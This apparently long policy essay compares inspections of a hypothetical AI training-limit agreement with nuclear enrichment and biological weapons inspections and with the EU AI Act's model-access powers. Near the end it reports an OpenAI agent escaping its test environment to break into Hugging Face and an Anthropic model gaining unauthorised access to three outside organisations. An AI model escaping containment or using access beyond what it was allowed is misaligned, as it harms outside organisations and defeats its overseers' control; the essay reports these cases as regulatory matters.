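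The Al-Shifa factory in Sudan, which the United States bombed in 1998 on suspicion of making EMPTA, a chemical used to produce the nerve agent VX, sold medicines for people and animals. The United Nations had approved a contract for it to supply veterinary medicine to Iraq, and foreigners who had worked there described an ordinary factory. US officials had not known that Salah Idris, a Saudi-based businessman, had bought it earlier that year. Idris hired Thomas Tullius, a chemist at Boston University, who took samples from the ruins and found no EMPTA. The United States had frozen Idris's money, but released it in 1999 after he sued, without defending its evidence in court.

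Senior officials from the Clinton administration continued to defend the strike. They argued that EMPTA had almost no other use, and a search of burnt ruins months later could have missed earlier traces. But they had relied on one sample that nobody could repeat, and had treated their ignorance of the factory's customers as evidence that it had none. Sudan asked for a United Nations investigation, which the United States opposed.

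At Kalaye, by contrast, the IAEA took the samples itself, showed Iran the results and spent two years testing Iran's explanation. If it had treated the 70% particles as proof in 2003, it would have accused Iran of something Iran probably had not done.

### What the signs would look like at a data centre

D is probably a real company, so inspectors are more likely to find a real business with one hidden activity than a false front. Signs of cover can help inspectors decide where to look, but honest firms show most of these signs too.

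Kalaye belonged to Iran's atomic energy organisation, and its main customer was the state's own enrichment plant. At D's site, inspectors would ask who paid for the chips and who can run jobs ahead of the customers' jobs. A hidden state owner would be a reason to look closer, but it would be weak evidence of cheating, because governments openly own shares in many technology firms and companies often use shell companies to hide their role in building data centres. Google, for example, negotiated for its site in Midlothian, Texas, under the name Sharka LLC to keep its plans quiet.

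Claims about customers are easier to check against the hardware. At $2 per chip per hour, a plausible rental price in 2025, 100,000 chips would earn $4.8 million a day, or about $139 million in the 29 days that a run at the limit would take. If D says that its chips spent the month serving paying customers, it should be able to show roughly that much income. A firm that uses the chips for its own free products would have users but no invoices. A young laboratory might have neither. For example, Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product.

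Inspectors can look for missing records in a company's accounts as well as false ones. At Gchine, Iran had plenty of purchase orders from 2002 onwards but none for the equipment in the disputed early period. Iran said the young company had bought most of its parts off the shelf. At D's site, the equivalent would be complete records for every month except the one under suspicion. Power bills can be checked against the electricity company's own copy. A site this size draws roughly 150 megawatts, and if it mainly serves the public, its use should rise and fall with customers' waking hours. Training keeps the load high day and night, but an honest firm can do the same by filling its quiet hours with research or cheap overnight work. A steady load therefore shows only that D's chips were busy.

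Changes to a story matter most when each one follows new evidence. Iran first dated its centrifuge programme to 1997 and called it home-grown. After IAEA experts judged that impossible, it moved the date to 1985 and admitted receiving foreign drawings. D might say its chips were serving customers, then, after seeing the power records, say they were doing internal research. Large honest companies contradict themselves too, often because a press officer answers before asking an engineer, but they usually correct the mistake before they are caught. A government that has lied may still be telling the truth on a particular point, as Iran was about most of the particles. In 2007 the IAEA found that Iran's revised account of its first centrifuge purchase was consistent with the agency's other information.

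Alterations before a visit are harder to interpret at a data centre than at a workshop. D replaces nearly 70 worn-out chips on an average day, so new equipment is not proof of tampering. Many honest firms also delete old logs on a schedule to save storage. Inspectors should ask for the written schedule and check the deletions against it. A deletion that breaks the schedule, after the inspectors have asked for the logs, would be hard to explain innocently.

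Delay also helps a cheat more at a data centre than at a nuclear site. Uranium particles survived months of renovation at Kalaye, but a deleted log leaves no such residue. In the 168 days between the IAEA's first visit and the start of the August sampling, D could finish five full runs and erase the records of each. Any request to inspect should therefore trigger an immediate duty to preserve the logs and the copies held by electricity and network companies.

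The most useful sign of a false front is the refusal of a decisive test that would reveal little else. By May 2003 Iran had shown inspectors the whole workshop but still refused swabs, which would have revealed far less about its machine designs than the inspectors had already seen. D would be doing much the same if it gave inspectors a tour of the chip hall but withheld the file showing which chips each job used and when. An honest firm worried only about the settings in that file would let inspectors see it with the settings covered. A ban on cameras is much weaker evidence, because plenty of ordinary factories ban visitors' cameras too. Iran barred the IAEA's cameras and electronic equipment from its centrifuge workshops in January 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Restricted Inspectors, IAEA Says*.

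### How far a sign should move the inspectors

A sign is stronger evidence of cheating when it is much more common at cheating sites than at honest ones. Suppose one in ten suspected sites hides a forbidden run. If 60% of cheating sites and 40% of honest ones are state-owned, then learning that a site is state-owned raises the chance that it is cheating only from 10% to about 14%. If half of cheating sites delete logs off schedule after an inspection request, but only 2% of honest ones do, then finding such a deletion raises the chance from 10% to about 74%.

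These percentages are invented, and nobody has inspected enough data centres to measure the real ones, but they show why a long list of weak signs can mislead. State ownership, few customers and thin accounts often occur together in a legal government laboratory, so inspectors who count them as three independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Inspectors make the same mistake if they count several reports from one informant as independent.

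## Inspections where the commercial secret was real

Some governments have kept inspectors away from their centrifuges to protect real commercial secrets, unlike Iran, which hid its centrifuges because it had broken its promises. A good centrifuge takes years to design, and an expert can learn a lot about the design from a few minutes beside one.

Inside a centrifuge's spinning tube, the heavier gas molecules, which contain uranium-238, concentrate near the wall, while the lighter ones, which contain uranium-235, stay nearer the middle. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, where each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. In theory, a tube's maximum output, measured in separative work units (SWU), rises with its length and with the fourth power of its wall speed, so spinning it 10% faster could yield up to 46% more. Real machines gain less, but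 still enough that manufacturers keep secret the materials that stop a fast tube from bursting and the bearings that hold it steady.

A leaked design can also help someone build a bomb. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Hiding a design from inspectors can therefore serve the purpose of the treaty they enforce, and the same would be true of hiding the weights of a dangerous AI model.

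But inspectors have a strong reason to look inside. In *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, Palmer and Milhollin (2004) estimate that enriching uranium for one bomb takes about 3,500 separative work units (SWU), of which more than 2,000 go into reaching 3.5% enrichment, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. The owner of a plant that makes only reactor fuel has therefore done over half the enrichment work for a bomb, and could do the rest by sending the fuel through the machines again.

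### How six countries opened their centrifuge halls

For more than a decade, governments and inspectorates could not agree on how close inspectors should get to the machines in uranium enrichment plants. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview transcript from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalled that when inspectors asked to enter the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, the operators refused and "all hell breaks loose". Inspectors could work outside the hall that housed the machines, but from there they could not rule out enrichment beyond the declared level.

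In November 1980 the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* describes the project's aim as credible inspection that protected sensitive information and put little burden on the operator.

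Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands enriched uranium together, but they disagreed badly during the talks, as Walker (2017) shows from government documents in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for Almelo. The United States also disagreed with West Germany and Japan about whether inspectors should look for undeclared activity at all. The negotiators never settled that question, but they agreed on specific measures that each government could accept for its own reasons.

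Limited-frequency unannounced access, adopted on 4 February 1983, lets inspectors ask without warning to enter the cascade hall of a uranium enrichment plant. They do this a few times a year, typically between four and twelve depending on the size of the plant. The operator has to admit them within two hours, which is long enough to cover sensitive parts but too short to rearrange a cascade's pipework and remove the traces of bomb-grade uranium. Most inspection work stays outside the hall, where inspectors weigh cylinders of uranium and take samples.

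In the hall, inspectors follow an agreed route, look at the pipes and hold a detector against the outside of one. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a known energy, so the instrument can compare their strength with the total amount of uranium in the gas. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards at centrifuge enrichment*, the result shows only whether the gas is below 20% enrichment. The test does not reveal how fast the centrifuges spin or what they are made of.

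The six countries agreed that the approach should apply equally to everyone who had the technology. Britain and the United States committed to it too, although as nuclear-weapon states they had no duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept inspection. As a result, no company had to let inspectors into its hall while a competitor in another of the six countries kept them out.

The method can miss an operator who understates what its machines can do and uses the spare capacity to make extra reactor-grade uranium, which would pass the 20% test. The inspectors do not measure the output of individual machines, because it is one of the secrets. *Effectiveness safeguards centrifuge enrichment plant* (1990) also warned that the six had designed the approach for plants of their own time, and that larger plants, with more sensitive information inside, needed a new study.

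### Brazil's covered centrifuges

Brazil has large uranium reserves but paid foreign companies to enrich its fuel. In 2000 its state nuclear company contracted with the navy to build an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, using centrifuges the navy had designed. When IAEA inspectors arrived in early 2004, they found parts of the site and its equipment hidden from view, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*. Brazil admitted this and offered to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and the area around it.

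Unlike State A, Brazil said what its secret was. According to MercoPress' *Nuclear plant inspectors in Brazil* (2004), science minister Eduardo Campos said that an electromagnetic device made the machines 30% more efficient and that Brazil had spent more than a billion dollars on the technology. Squassoni and Fite, in *Brazil as Litmus Test*, described the device more specifically, as a design with two magnetic bearings where others used one. The foreign ministry said that inspections must give effective control over the nuclear material and also protect technological secrets, according to EBC's *Foreign ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004).

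It was unclear how valuable the secret was. Some critics said that Urenco, a company with British, German and Dutch owners, had tried a similar design and dropped it as inefficient. Making its own fuel would save Brazil $10 million to $12 million a year, so recovering its billion-dollar investment would take more than 80 years. The investment made commercial sense only if Brazil could export, which it reportedly had no plans to do before 2015.

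Brazil's offer to let inspectors measure everything that went in and out also left a gap. Making 1 kg of fuel enriched to 3.5% uranium-235 takes about 7.8 kg of natural uranium and leaves about 6.8 kg of depleted uranium, if the leftovers still contain 0.3% uranium-235. Inspectors can check that the three weights agree, but uranium that entered and left through a hidden pipe would not be included in any of them. Palmer and Milhollin pointed out that Brazil could then build up a stockpile while the inspectors thought the plant was just inefficient.

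Brazil replied that the IAEA had accepted a similar screen for years at the navy's small pilot plant. Palmer and Milhollin answered that a diversion would be easier to hide in a bigger plant. Some uranium always sticks in the pipes and machines, so the accounts never balance exactly, and the unexplained remainder grows with the size of the plant. They estimated that Resende's first stage could make enough uranium for five or six warheads a year, and the finished plant enough for more than fifty.

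Palmer and Milhollin doubted that Brazil feared leaks at all, and thought the screen more likely hid where the centrifuges had come from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, who had worked for a German company that developed centrifuges for Urenco. Germany wanted him for selling blueprints to Iraq, and they cited evidence that he and other experts had helped Brazil too. Campos insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. But even Palmer and Milhollin saw little evidence that Brazil wanted a bomb. If they were right about the centrifuges, Brazil gave a false reason for its secrecy without hiding a weapons programme. Inspectors at D's site should remember that D might also give a false reason without hiding a violation.

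The other worry was that Iran, which was building its own enrichment plant, could demand any concession Brazil obtained, since the treaty gave no legal ground for treating the two countries differently. The American government said publicly that nobody should confuse the two, but an inspectorate cannot base its rules on trust in a particular government.

### What the inspectors finally saw

On 19 October 2004 three inspectors spent a day at Resende under limits agreed the day before. They were there partly to judge whether those limits would impede their work, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). They could see the centrifuges' pipes and valves, but panels hid the rest, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. They returned on 16 November to check information Brazil had supplied. Nine days later the IAEA's director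 general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle that would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercial sensitivity, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

Squassoni and Fite describe the apparent terms. Brazil could cover the bearings in the plant's first module, which would hold four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. The IAEA would add cameras, seals or similar measures where gas entered and left the cascades.

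This division gave each side most of what it needed. Inspectors could follow the uranium through the pipes, while Brazil kept the bearings hidden because they show how well the centrifuges spin. Brazil had hidden both on the early tours. Brazil also had a reason to settle, because the plant could not start enriching until the IAEA had accepted the arrangements. D's chips, by contrast, would keep running throughout a dispute over access.

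IAEA officials were reportedly confident that the arrangement was enough, and the agency has reported no diversion from the plant since. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006, according to Morrison, a researcher at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. ABACC, a joint Brazilian and Argentine inspectorate, also checks the two countries' plants. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) reports 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries and mentions unannounced and short-notice inspections with the IAEA.

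Brazil had no Additional Protocol when it made the deal. This was a weakness, because without one the IAEA has much less power to search for a second, secret plant outside Resende. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy rejected further treaty restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming. *Techno-Scientific Sovereignty and Echoes of the Cold War* (Primo, Barros and García Rodríguez, 2025) supports Brazil's position and describes the 2004 dispute as the moment when the country secured its industrial property rights. That seems fair, and Brazil did so without closing the Resende plant to inspectors.

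### Visits to drug companies after 1992

Biology has no equivalent of the 20% test. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and staff can clean it between batches. An inspector who finds anthrax in a laboratory still has to find out what it is for.

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites. Russia had admitted that the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme, and the other two wanted proof that the work had stopped. Their joint statement allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, samples, interviews and recordings. The visits would start in Russia, followed by comparable ones in America and Britain. The statement also made access subject to the need to respect proprietary information "on the basis of agreed principles", but did not set out those principles.

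American and British teams visited Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, including some that had belonged to Biopreparat. Russian teams then made their own visits, which included facilities of the drug company Pfizer in the United States and Evans Medical in Liverpool. One of the Pfizer sites, at Vigo in Indiana, occupied a plant the US Army had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons. Pfizer had produced antibiotics there for decades, but the Russians reportedly treated the plant's history and equipment as signs of a remaining military capacity.

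Pfizer had done nothing to prompt the visit, but it had to show foreign officials around its plants because its government needed something to offer in return for access to Russia. The company then faced the officials' suspicions, and the episode added to the American drug industry's distrust of routine inspection. Commercial secrecy also gave each government a respectable reason to limit a visit. Because there were no agreed principles, hosts and visitors had to argue over the limits case by case.

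The dispute over reciprocity did even more damage. The Americans and British cared most about Russia's military laboratories, which the plan had left for a later stage. Russia wanted equal rights in return, and the three countries never agreed on rules for those visits. The process gradually stopped in the mid-1990s without any American or British inspector entering a Russian military biological site under the agreement.

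### Why the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and by July 2001 its parties had spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits. The chairman of the talks, Tibor Toth, had produced a 218-page compromise text. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support it, even with changes.

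The full speech, in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), makes two arguments. The first is that visits would not catch cheats. Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work. Inspectors would see a few of them, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. American officials had studied even the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that the results would still not be useful, accurate or complete.

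Mahley also argued that visits would endanger company and defence secrets. A plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market and its likely profits, and its efficiency can come from an ordinary arrangement of equipment. Companies could use the draft's protections to cover such things, but they could never be sure what an inspector might infer from the rest. Heavy use of the protections might look suspicious, and a rival could exploit that with a false accusation. The company would then lose business before it could clear its name.

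PhRMA, the American drug industry's association, accepted investigations that followed a specific accusation but opposed routine visits. The American chemical industry, by contrast, had helped design the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention a decade earlier and then lobbied for the treaty.

Three British academics, Pearson, Dando and Sims, answered Mahley point by point in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001). They argued that the draft already had more safeguards for commercial information than the chemical convention had when its negotiators finished it. The OPCW had since added detailed confidentiality rules. The paper also quoted Mahley's testimony to Congress ten months earlier, in which he said that the United States had lost no sensitive commercial information through chemical inspections and that officials were confident of achieving equal protection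 for biology.

Their figures make a persuasive case that the burden would be small. No country would receive more than seven randomly selected visits a year, each by at most four people for at most two days, or 56 person-days in total. Perhaps four of the visits would go to industry. By comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration was making about 22,000 inspections a year.

Governments had also rehearsed the visits. Pearson and colleagues list eleven reports of practice visits between 1996 and 2000, from countries as different as Switzerland, Brazil and Iran, at vaccine plants, drug companies and biodefence sites. They conclude that the risk to proprietary information was minimal. This evidence is limited because governments that wanted a protocol organised the visits and chose the hosts. The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration also overlooks that its inspectors answer to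 American courts and that none of them represents a foreign competitor.

The critics had the stronger argument on secrecy, but they did less well against Mahley's claim that the visits would find nothing. They replied that the protocol was supposed to build confidence, that it would be much better than the voluntary declarations it would supplement, and that it covered only the most relevant sites, which numbered in the tens in countries such as Canada and Italy. They also noted that the United States had itself asked for fewer sites to be declared and was now complaining that the list was incomplete. Even if these points are right, a cheating state could still have put its weapons work in a laboratory it had no duty to declare.

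The decisive weakness was probably that the inspections could not reliably expose cheating. A government will risk some commercial information for an inspection that would expose a cheat, but even a small leak seems unacceptable if the inspection cannot do that. Mahley's two arguments therefore supported each other, and better confidentiality rules would have dealt with only one of them.

The United States rejected the protocol without breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, because it was refusing a new duty, as any state may, and remained bound by the ban on the weapons themselves. State A, by contrast, had already accepted its duty. Still, the American decision arguably did more harm than a single refusal would have, because the negotiations never recovered and every other party lost the inspections too.

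### What AI has in common with enrichment and biology

The enrichment arrangements worked largely because inspectors had a number to check. An AI agreement that limits training operations would also give them one, since whether any run exceeded 10^26 operations is a pass-or-fail question like the 20% enrichment test. But inspectors at Almelo could test the gas in the pipe at that moment, while a finished training run leaves only records and a model. An agreement that restricted training methods, as MIRI's draft does, would make AI inspections more like biological ones, because inspectors would have to check more than a number.

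Inspectors also need a manageable number of sites. Crossing the limit within a year takes about 8,000 H100-class chips running at 40% of top speed, and few buildings hold that many. A developer might split a run between several sites, so the list would have to include somewhat smaller ones. But a threshold as low as MIRI's 16 chips would leave inspectors with something like Mahley's tens of thousands of laboratories.

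If the two-hour rule applied to AI, a hidden run could not get far between the request and the visit, because in that time D's site could perform only about 0.3% of the operations needed to reach the limit. But D could erase its logs in two hours, so short notice works for AI only if D is already unable to alter them.

Settling the limits beforehand would also make Mahley's point about suspicion less of a problem. Once the IAEA had agreed to the covers at Resende, nobody there had reason to be suspicious of a covered bearing. If the agreement lists what D may hide, D can hide it without looking guilty. Brazil's redesigned casings suggest that new data centres should be built with such protection. AI methods change much faster than centrifuges, so the parties would need to revisit the list every year or so.

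Equal treatment may be the hardest feature to copy. The countries in the Hexapartite project each had their own technology to protect, which gave them a reason to keep the rules both strict and bearable. The United States and China could strike a similar bargain over AI. Most other members of an agreement would have no leading developer, so they would send inspectors abroad but have little at home to inspect. Developers would reasonably ask what those inspectors' governments stood to gain. Choosing sites by a published rule would at least keep any one company out of Pfizer's position.

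Governments could start running practice inspections now, since these need no treaty. If State A's own officials had already run one at D's site and found that it did not reveal D's methods, State A would struggle to argue that an inspection must reveal them.

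## How the EU AI Office gets access to models and guards what it learns

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can already order companies that offer general-purpose AI models on the EU market to open those models to its evaluators. It has had this power since 2 August 2026. The most advanced of these models come mainly from American companies, so the Commission faces a version of the problem at D's gate, as an outside authority asking foreign companies for their most valuable secrets.

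The EU's power to get access to models comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law, and a Commission department called the AI Office does most of the enforcement. The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) that carry "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that risk once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the limit in the example case. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft.

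### From a question to an order

The AI Office usually begins with documents. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may ask a developer for the technical records the Act already requires it to keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The records cover the model's architecture, the number of weights, the training methods, and the number of operations and the time that training took. If D sold its model in the EU, it would have to put in writing what the inspectors want to know and much more.

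The Office can also open a structured dialogue before it asks for documents or access. In the dialogue, the developer explains how it tests the model and what safeguards it uses, and it can point out which items are sensitive while the Office is still deciding what to demand. The European Commission describes such talks as its preferred first step. The Office can end the dialogue at any time and order the developer to provide documents or access, so a developer cannot prolong the talks for years, as China's regulators did with American audit inspectors.

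Under Article 92, the Office may order access to a model and evaluate it only to check compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The request for access must include reasons and a deadline, and the Commission can send its own staff or appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

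A developer that refuses access faces a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's safety rules, failing to give access or answering a request misleadingly, if it did so intentionally or negligently. It doesn't have to prove that the developer was hiding a dangerous model. An AI agreement could likewise make refusal itself a breach, so that the inspectorate wouldn't have to show that a forbidden run took place.

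### What the evaluators can reach

The European Commission adopted the detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, on 20 July 2026, and they took effect on 10 August. Each access decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions of access. It can also set a minimum speed so that a developer cannot comply by providing a connection too slow to use.

The lightest form of access is an application programming interface (API), the channel through which customers' software sends questions to a model. This shows evaluators what a customer would see. But developers usually put filters between the customer and the model, so a harmless answer may come from the filter. The regulation therefore allows deeper access:

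- internal access, up to and beyond what the developer's own employees have
- the source code and the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running

With the weights, evaluators can run the model without its filters, or train it a little further to find abilities that don't normally show. They can study the calculations behind an answer by watching the system's state. The developer may not add technical obstacles that materially impede the evaluation. But the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission cannot routinely demand everything on the list.

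The most contentious rule lets the Commission tell a developer to disable any logging that could record what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The rule has a sound reason, since a developer that could read the test questions could train its model to pass them. But a developer without logs also loses the best evidence of a leak. MIRI's draft agreement takes the opposite approach and requires inspectors' access to be logged and supervised. An earlier draft of the regulation would also have let the Commission order developers to remove logging measures, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

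The words "to the extent necessary" leave room for a compromise. A developer could stop recording the evaluators' questions but keep recording every file that leaves its servers, which would catch someone copying the weights without revealing the tests. The regulation doesn't require this, so a developer would have to ask for it in the dialogue.

### Who does the evaluating

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will probably need outside experts for any large evaluation. The Commission can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or by ordinary public procurement.

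Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with developers, and any contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months, including contracts with rivals of the developer being inspected. The regulation does not ban experts who have such ties, which is realistic because many of the people able to test a leading model have worked for a company that makes one. A developer might still object to an expert who was advising its main competitor eight months ago.

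D could send the Commission reasoned observations about that person but could not veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if D's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. Governments have more control under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets them reject inspectors in advance.

Experts must also promise confidentiality, and the Commission must check their information security before it appoints them. It can dismiss any expert who lets that security lapse.

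### What developers get in return

Article 78, the Act's main confidentiality rule, obliges the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. It has exceptions taken from the EU's trade secrets law, for example for whistleblowers who expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must keep it secure and must delete it when they no longer need it. Under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, EU officials also have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs. The Act extends that duty to the outside experts.

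Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission may still share confidential information, where necessary, with regulators in non-EU countries with which it has an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. A developer could reasonably ask which countries those are before giving access.

When the Commission opens a case that may end in a fine, stricter rules apply to the documents it has collected. It can require companies to mark their business secrets in each document, justify each claim, and supply a redacted version with a short description of every redaction. If a company does not do this in time, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) had identified secrecy claims as an enforcement problem under the Act, and this rule would defeat the least supported ones, such as "D's trade secrets". Hattingh proposed a similar check for American transparency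 laws.

If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, the company has a week to object. The Commission must then give reasons in a formal decision and wait at least another week before disclosing anything. This gives the company a chance to ask a court to stop the disclosure, though two weeks is little time to do so.

The regulation also has to protect companies' secrets from their competitors. Suppose the Commission accuses developer D of understating its model's risks, and relies partly on test results from a competitor, developer E. D has a right to see the evidence against it, but E has a right to keep its methods from D. D's own staff would receive every document mentioned in the accusation with E's secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, hired by D and named to the Commission in advance, could read the full file.

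These advisers may not pass on what they read, even to D. The Commission decides whether they read the file electronically or at its own premises. An adviser who takes a job with D or a company in the same markets, during the investigation or in the three years after it, must tell the Commission and confirm that their access has ended. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document from the advisers too.

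Merger and antitrust lawyers have worked under similar rules for years. The method puts the accused at a real disadvantage, because D's engineers may be the only people who could spot a mistake in E's results, and D's advisers can't show them those results. The advisers can only ask the Commission, within a week, for a version with the secrets removed. An AI agreement could use the same method. If State B wanted to check the inspectorate's findings about State A, a few named experts could read D's chip logs in a closed room, and State B's own developers would never see them.

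### Why secrecy does not excuse a refusal in EU law

EU courts settled the question in competition law cases, decades before the AI Act. In the early 1980s ECS, a small British firm, complained that AKZO Chemie, a much larger chemicals company, was cutting prices to drive it out of a market. The Commission collected documents from AKZO and gave some of them to ECS, which wanted to use them in an English lawsuit.

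In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), the Court of Justice ruled that a complainant may never receive documents that contain business secrets. The Commission decides whether a document contains any, but it must hear the company first, give reasons, and leave the company time to go to court before it hands the document over. The Commission had sent AKZO's documents to the complainant, ECS, before AKZO could sue, so the Court annulled its decision. The judgment did not affect the Commission's power to collect the documents.

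*SEP v Commission* (1994) is closer to State A's refusal, because the company withheld a document from the Commission itself. SEP, a joint company of the Dutch electricity producers, had a contract to buy gas from Statoil of Norway. It refused the Commission's demand to see the contract because the rules then in force required the Commission to pass such documents to national governments, and the Dutch state partly owned Gasunie, which competed with Statoil to sell gas to SEP.

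The Court thought SEP's fear was reasonable because Dutch officials, even if they kept the contract secret, might be unable to forget its terms when they helped set Gasunie's policy. SEP still had to give the Commission the contract, but the Commission could not send it to the Dutch government until it had issued a reasoned decision and SEP had had a chance to challenge that decision in court.

The law restricts what the authority does with a document after reading it, because that is what can harm the company. If companies could refuse access by claiming trade secrecy, the Commission could not check their claims, since it has to read a document to judge whether it contains a secret. EU law does let companies withhold some papers, such as letters from independent lawyers about their defence, but not because they contain trade secrets.

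The Court applied the same idea to an algorithm in 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit score, and the firm that produced the score would not explain it, citing trade secrets. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court held that the firm must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much the customer should see. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) discusses the case as a model for the Act.

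Under this reasoning, State A could not keep D's logs from the inspectorate, but it could object to where the inspectorate sends them. For instance, it could insist that no member government receives them without a decision State A can contest. *SEP* also gives State A an argument about the inspectors themselves, since one on loan from a government with its own AI developers will go home knowing what D's logs contained, whatever the rules on documents.

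### A developer that refuses to hand over its weights

D sells its model in the EU and has published a report stating that the model cannot plan a serious cyberattack. Outside researchers disagree. The AI Office asks for D's test results under Article 91, and D sends a summary. In the dialogue that follows, D admits it ran most of the tests with the filters on. The Office decides that the documents are insufficient, and the Commission orders D to give three experts access to the weights within four weeks, without logging their questions. D refuses, citing its trade secrets.

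The refusal fails legally, but D could make a much better argument about the form of access, because experts can have access to the weights without receiving a copy. D could offer them terminals at its own site, with the filters off and every function that its engineers have, while the weights stay on its servers. The Commission would then struggle to show that taking a copy was strictly necessary. If D offered only the public API, with the filters on, it would impose the kind of obstacle the regulation forbids. Some methods go further and let evaluators test a model while making it impossible for them to copy it.

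D can ask the EU's courts to annul the order, but a lawsuit does not suspend it. To get it suspended, D would have to persuade a judge that obeying would cause serious harm that a later victory could not undo. That would be easier to argue if the weights were going to a competitor or the public rather than to officials and experts who must keep them secret.

If D still refuses, the Commission can open proceedings and send D its preliminary findings. D then has at least 21 days, up from 14 in the draft, to reply in no more than 50 pages. Only after that can the Commission fine D. If D rents out its 100,000 chips at $2 an hour all year, it earns about $1.75 billion, so the fine could be at most about $53 million. Training a model at the 10^26 limit costs more, at least $60 million. A developer that feared losing its weights might rationally keep refusing and pay the fine.

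D's access to the European market is worth more than that. Under Article 93, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a fifth of D's sales were in the EU, exclusion would cost it about $350 million a year. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious concern, and D has prevented the evaluation. The Commission would therefore have to rely on its power to restrict or withdraw the model, which has no such condition. In an emergency, it could also block the model temporarily if it found an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

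These provisions don't let the Commission presume that D's model is dangerous because D kept the evaluators out. The Commission can punish the refusal, but it still won't know whether the model is dangerous. Waiting would also be fairly safe for D, though not indefinitely. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each new request or proceeding restarts the five years, up to a total of ten.

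### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 developers received one, mostly companies that had not already been talking to the Office informally. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency.

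Two harder cases arose that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By mid-October the Office had sent requests to both companies because it thought the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report.

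In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December it said it was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission does not appear to have issued an access decision under Article 92, so the rules on weights, logging and outside experts are untested and any praise for them is provisional. The pace is also a concern, because the first requests went out 104 days before 6 December, long enough for D's site to finish three full runs at the limit and start a fourth.

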